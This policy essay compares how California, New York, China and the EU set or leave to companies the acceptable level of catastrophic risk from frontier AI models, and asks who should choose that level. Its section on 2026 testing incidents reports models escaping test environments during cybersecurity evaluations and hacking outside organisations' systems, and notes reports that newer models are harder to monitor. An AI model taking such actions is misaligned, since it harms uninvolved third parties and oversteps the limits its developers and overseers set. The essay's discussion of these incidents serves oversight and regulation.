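California's law, SB 53, defines the harm it is meant to prevent more exactly than most company frameworks do. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

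- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

HSE's criterion for major industrial sites also starts at 50 people, but it includes a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law specifies which disasters a developer has to plan for but sets no numerical limit on their probability. A developer that estimated the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year could therefore argue that the risk was not "material".

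The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is a pre-AI baseline, so a developer can't excuse its model's output by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, which mitigations it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On one reading, a company could raise a threshold, release a model under the new one, and tell the public almost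 a month later.

A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, failing to publish it or making misleading statements about it. This gives companies a reason to publish vague thresholds, which are much harder to break than strict, measurable ones. The law's defenders can answer that publication at least lets outsiders compare strict and vague thresholds.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled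 on California's, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It drops the ban on risky releases and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the requirement for outside audits.

The final New York law is still tougher than California's in some ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. That office might eventually specify how developers must describe or justify a threshold.

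Both laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was also urging Congress to override such laws, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

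Congress has not set a federal limit. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. An intolerable-risk threshold is supposed to apply much earlier, while there is still time to add safeguards. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

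### China's frameworks

The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers a wider range of risks than either American law, including the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of AI. It sorts risks into five grades based on the AI's purpose, its capability and how widely people use it. It gives no death or damage figures and doesn't require developers to publish their own thresholds.

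The framework is guidance, so regulators can't use it to stop a release, but they have other rules they can use. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under the accompanying technical requirements, at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable. California and New York have no such limit set by the government and checked before release. But the test mostly concerns forbidden content, so a model could pass and still be very good at helping someone make a pathogen.

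The July 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, came closer to an intolerable-risk threshold. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that marks intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the model needs stronger mitigations and a controlled release. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. To decide where a model falls, assessors consider where it will operate, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

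In tests published with the framework, no model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. Those models are now well behind the frontier. The framework is voluntary, and the organisations that set its thresholds helped run the tests. China may turn some of the framework into law. According to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

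| Instrument | Harm it covers | Must developers state thresholds? | Can an authority stop or withdraw a model under it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Yes, at a level they choose | No | In force |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Same figures | Yes, at a level they choose | No | In force from January 2027 |
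| China, Framework 2.0 | Weapons, loss of control and many others, without figures | No | No, but separate rules cover public services | Guidance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Misuse and loss of control, among others | It supplies red and yellow lines | No, the developer suspends its own work | Voluntary |
| EU, AI Act and Code | Systemic risks, without a casualty limit | Signatories define their own tiers | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 |

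### The Commission's powers and first requests

The duties on providers of the most capable models had applied in the EU for a year before anyone could enforce them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers that the Commission gained on 2 August 2026, which it exercises through its AI Office:

- **Documents.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance.
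- **Evaluations.** Under Article 92, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. It can do this when the documents are insufficient or when its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk.
- **Measures.** Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
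- **Fines.** Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial by comparison.

The Commission can use all these powers without saying how much risk is acceptable, but it could set limits for individual companies. When it is considering measures against a provider, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. For example, a provider might promise not to release any model above a certain hacking score until its safeguards had stopped 99% of simulated attackers. If the Commission made that promise binding, it would become a public authority's limit, though only for that provider. Christoph warns that if the first negotiations produce only vague assurances,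 other companies will conclude that the AI Office doesn't want a confrontation.

The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Christoph describes the Commission unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation from the policy organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

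The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Only some of the most advanced developers had to answer questions about safety, so the safety inquiry was smaller than early coverage suggested. The Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. None of the reported questions was about how a company had chosen its acceptable level of risk.

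In October the Commission published a report on who inside a company should be responsible for that risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's Commitment 8, under which a provider assigns four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company handles systemic risk | A committee of the board |
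| Ownership | Managing the risk from particular models | The head of research or of a product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking on them | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole arrangement works | An internal auditor, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation is meant to stop the executive who wants to launch a model from being the only person to judge its risk. The report adds a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Following the checklist would correct some of the faults SaferAI's graders found that are easiest to fix, such as missing risk committees and internal auditors. However, the officers in these separate roles would still be applying a limit that their own company had chosen.

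### The testing incidents of 2026

The most awkward test of these rules came from models that were not serving customers at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

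By September Anthropic had counted a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

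OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in a report carried by Euronext. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the OpenAI incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. California's rules would probably not have covered any of these cases. Under those rules, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the other categories require great damage, stolen weights or a model that deceives its developer.

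On a plain reading of the Code, each company had to restart its assessment cycle. A serious incident involving a similar model is a reason to reassess a model already on the market, so each company had to check whether the products it was selling shared the fault. For a model still in development, the provider has no published justification to update, but it may continue development only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The provider must also review its framework early if it has grounds to doubt the framework. An escape from a test environment for dangerous abilities is a good reason for doubt, because the test itself has become a source of harm.

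Whether the Act required any of this is disputed. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and neither company had planned to test its model on a third party's servers.

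The Commission's better argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have very little effect. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also would not apply to a model that was already on the EU market. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, in June.

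OpenAI interrupted some of its training, as described earlier. Constantin reports that the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent the companies formal requests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

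The answers are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether either company lowered a threshold or only repaired its test environment. On 6 December Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the answers. Formal investigations could open that month or in January.

Repairing the test environment may not be enough, because companies run so many tests. If a company runs 20,000 test sessions a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the internet by mistake, the company should expect two failures a year and has about an 86% chance of at least one. A limit on this risk therefore has to cover the whole testing programme. California's law partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Here too, the developer decides how much of that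 risk to accept.

### Who should choose the level

The best case for leaving the choice to companies is that they know their models and can revise a limit in weeks, whereas a legislature may take years. Even Martino Lena, who wants regulators to see much more of what companies decide, thinks it overly optimistic to ask for fixed safety standards while the technology is changing this fast (*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

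Knowing a model well helps a company estimate a risk, but not decide whether other people should bear it. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes in tests of its abilities, which makes OpenAI more likely to overrate the model than to miss a danger. That decision rests on a defensible judgment about which mistake is worse, which no experiment could have settled. Setting a risk limit requires the same kind of judgment. Better science might show that a release adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster, but it can't show that this risk is tolerable. The company also has a financial interest in the release that most of the possible victims don't share.

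Public agencies usually set the limits for reactors, medicines and aircraft because a regulator has no product to sell, answers to an elected government and can hold every company to the same standard. The AI Office, however, is short of staff and depends on the companies for much of its evidence. Regulators can also be too strict, as British ministers now say of the nuclear sector. An EU limit also doesn't protect Europeans from models that developers elsewhere release under looser rules, although access to the EU market gives the Commission some influence over foreign companies.

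Standards bodies are well placed to settle how to run an uplift trial or report a jailbreak rate, because they bring together engineers from many companies and countries and their documents are easier to update than statutes. They are less suited to choosing the acceptable level of risk, and they have generally avoided doing so. Under ISO 14971, for example, makers of medical devices choose their own acceptable level. Company employees also do much of the work on standards committees, so a limit set by such a committee might differ little from one the companies wrote themselves.

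The argument for public panels goes back to HSE's view that the people who bear a risk should make the final decision about it. A government could bring together a few hundred randomly chosen citizens, let them question experts, and ask what yearly chance of 1,000 deaths they would accept in return for faster medical research. However, their answer might depend on how the organisers described the benefits, and they would have to rely on probabilities that the experts themselves distrust. The panel couldn't convert its answer into a score on a hacking test, but another group could do that if the developer derives capability thresholds from a risk limit, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

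The most workable arrangement is probably for a public authority to set the risk limit after consulting the people at risk, for technical bodies to translate it into tests, and for companies to show that they pass. The second step is currently missing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, finds that companies' biological evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If the Commission announced a limit now, it would struggle to tell which models met it. The report recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold, both of which would be useful whoever sets the limit.

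Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a value judgement, and require every company to state its choice at each. Companies would still make the decisions, but the Office could see which company was consistently the most lenient. An open letter from Pour Demain and other groups, described in Uuk's newsletter, calls on the EU to build the capacity to check whether companies' statements are true, for example by verifying evaluation results. The letter seems right to put verification first, since comparing unverified statements would favour the company that exaggerated most.

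Evidence on what experts prefer is limited. The figures that Raman and colleagues cite come from *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey led by Risto Uuk, who also writes the newsletter. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 possible measures. Support for intolerable-risk thresholds set by third parties ranged from 51% to 78%, depending on the kind of risk. Incident reporting, pre-release outside audits and pre-release risk assessments each had more than 60% support for every kind of risk.

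These experts therefore agreed somewhat more consistently on outside checks than on outside limits. But the survey is a weak guide to who should set limits, because its questions were mainly about whether measures would be effective and feasible rather than who has the right to decide. A "third party" could also be a regulator, a standards body or a citizens' panel. Specialists in AI and its dangers can't speak for everyone who would bear the risk.

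Governments have not agreed on a shared risk threshold. At Seoul in 2024, ministers hoped to develop proposals for one. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
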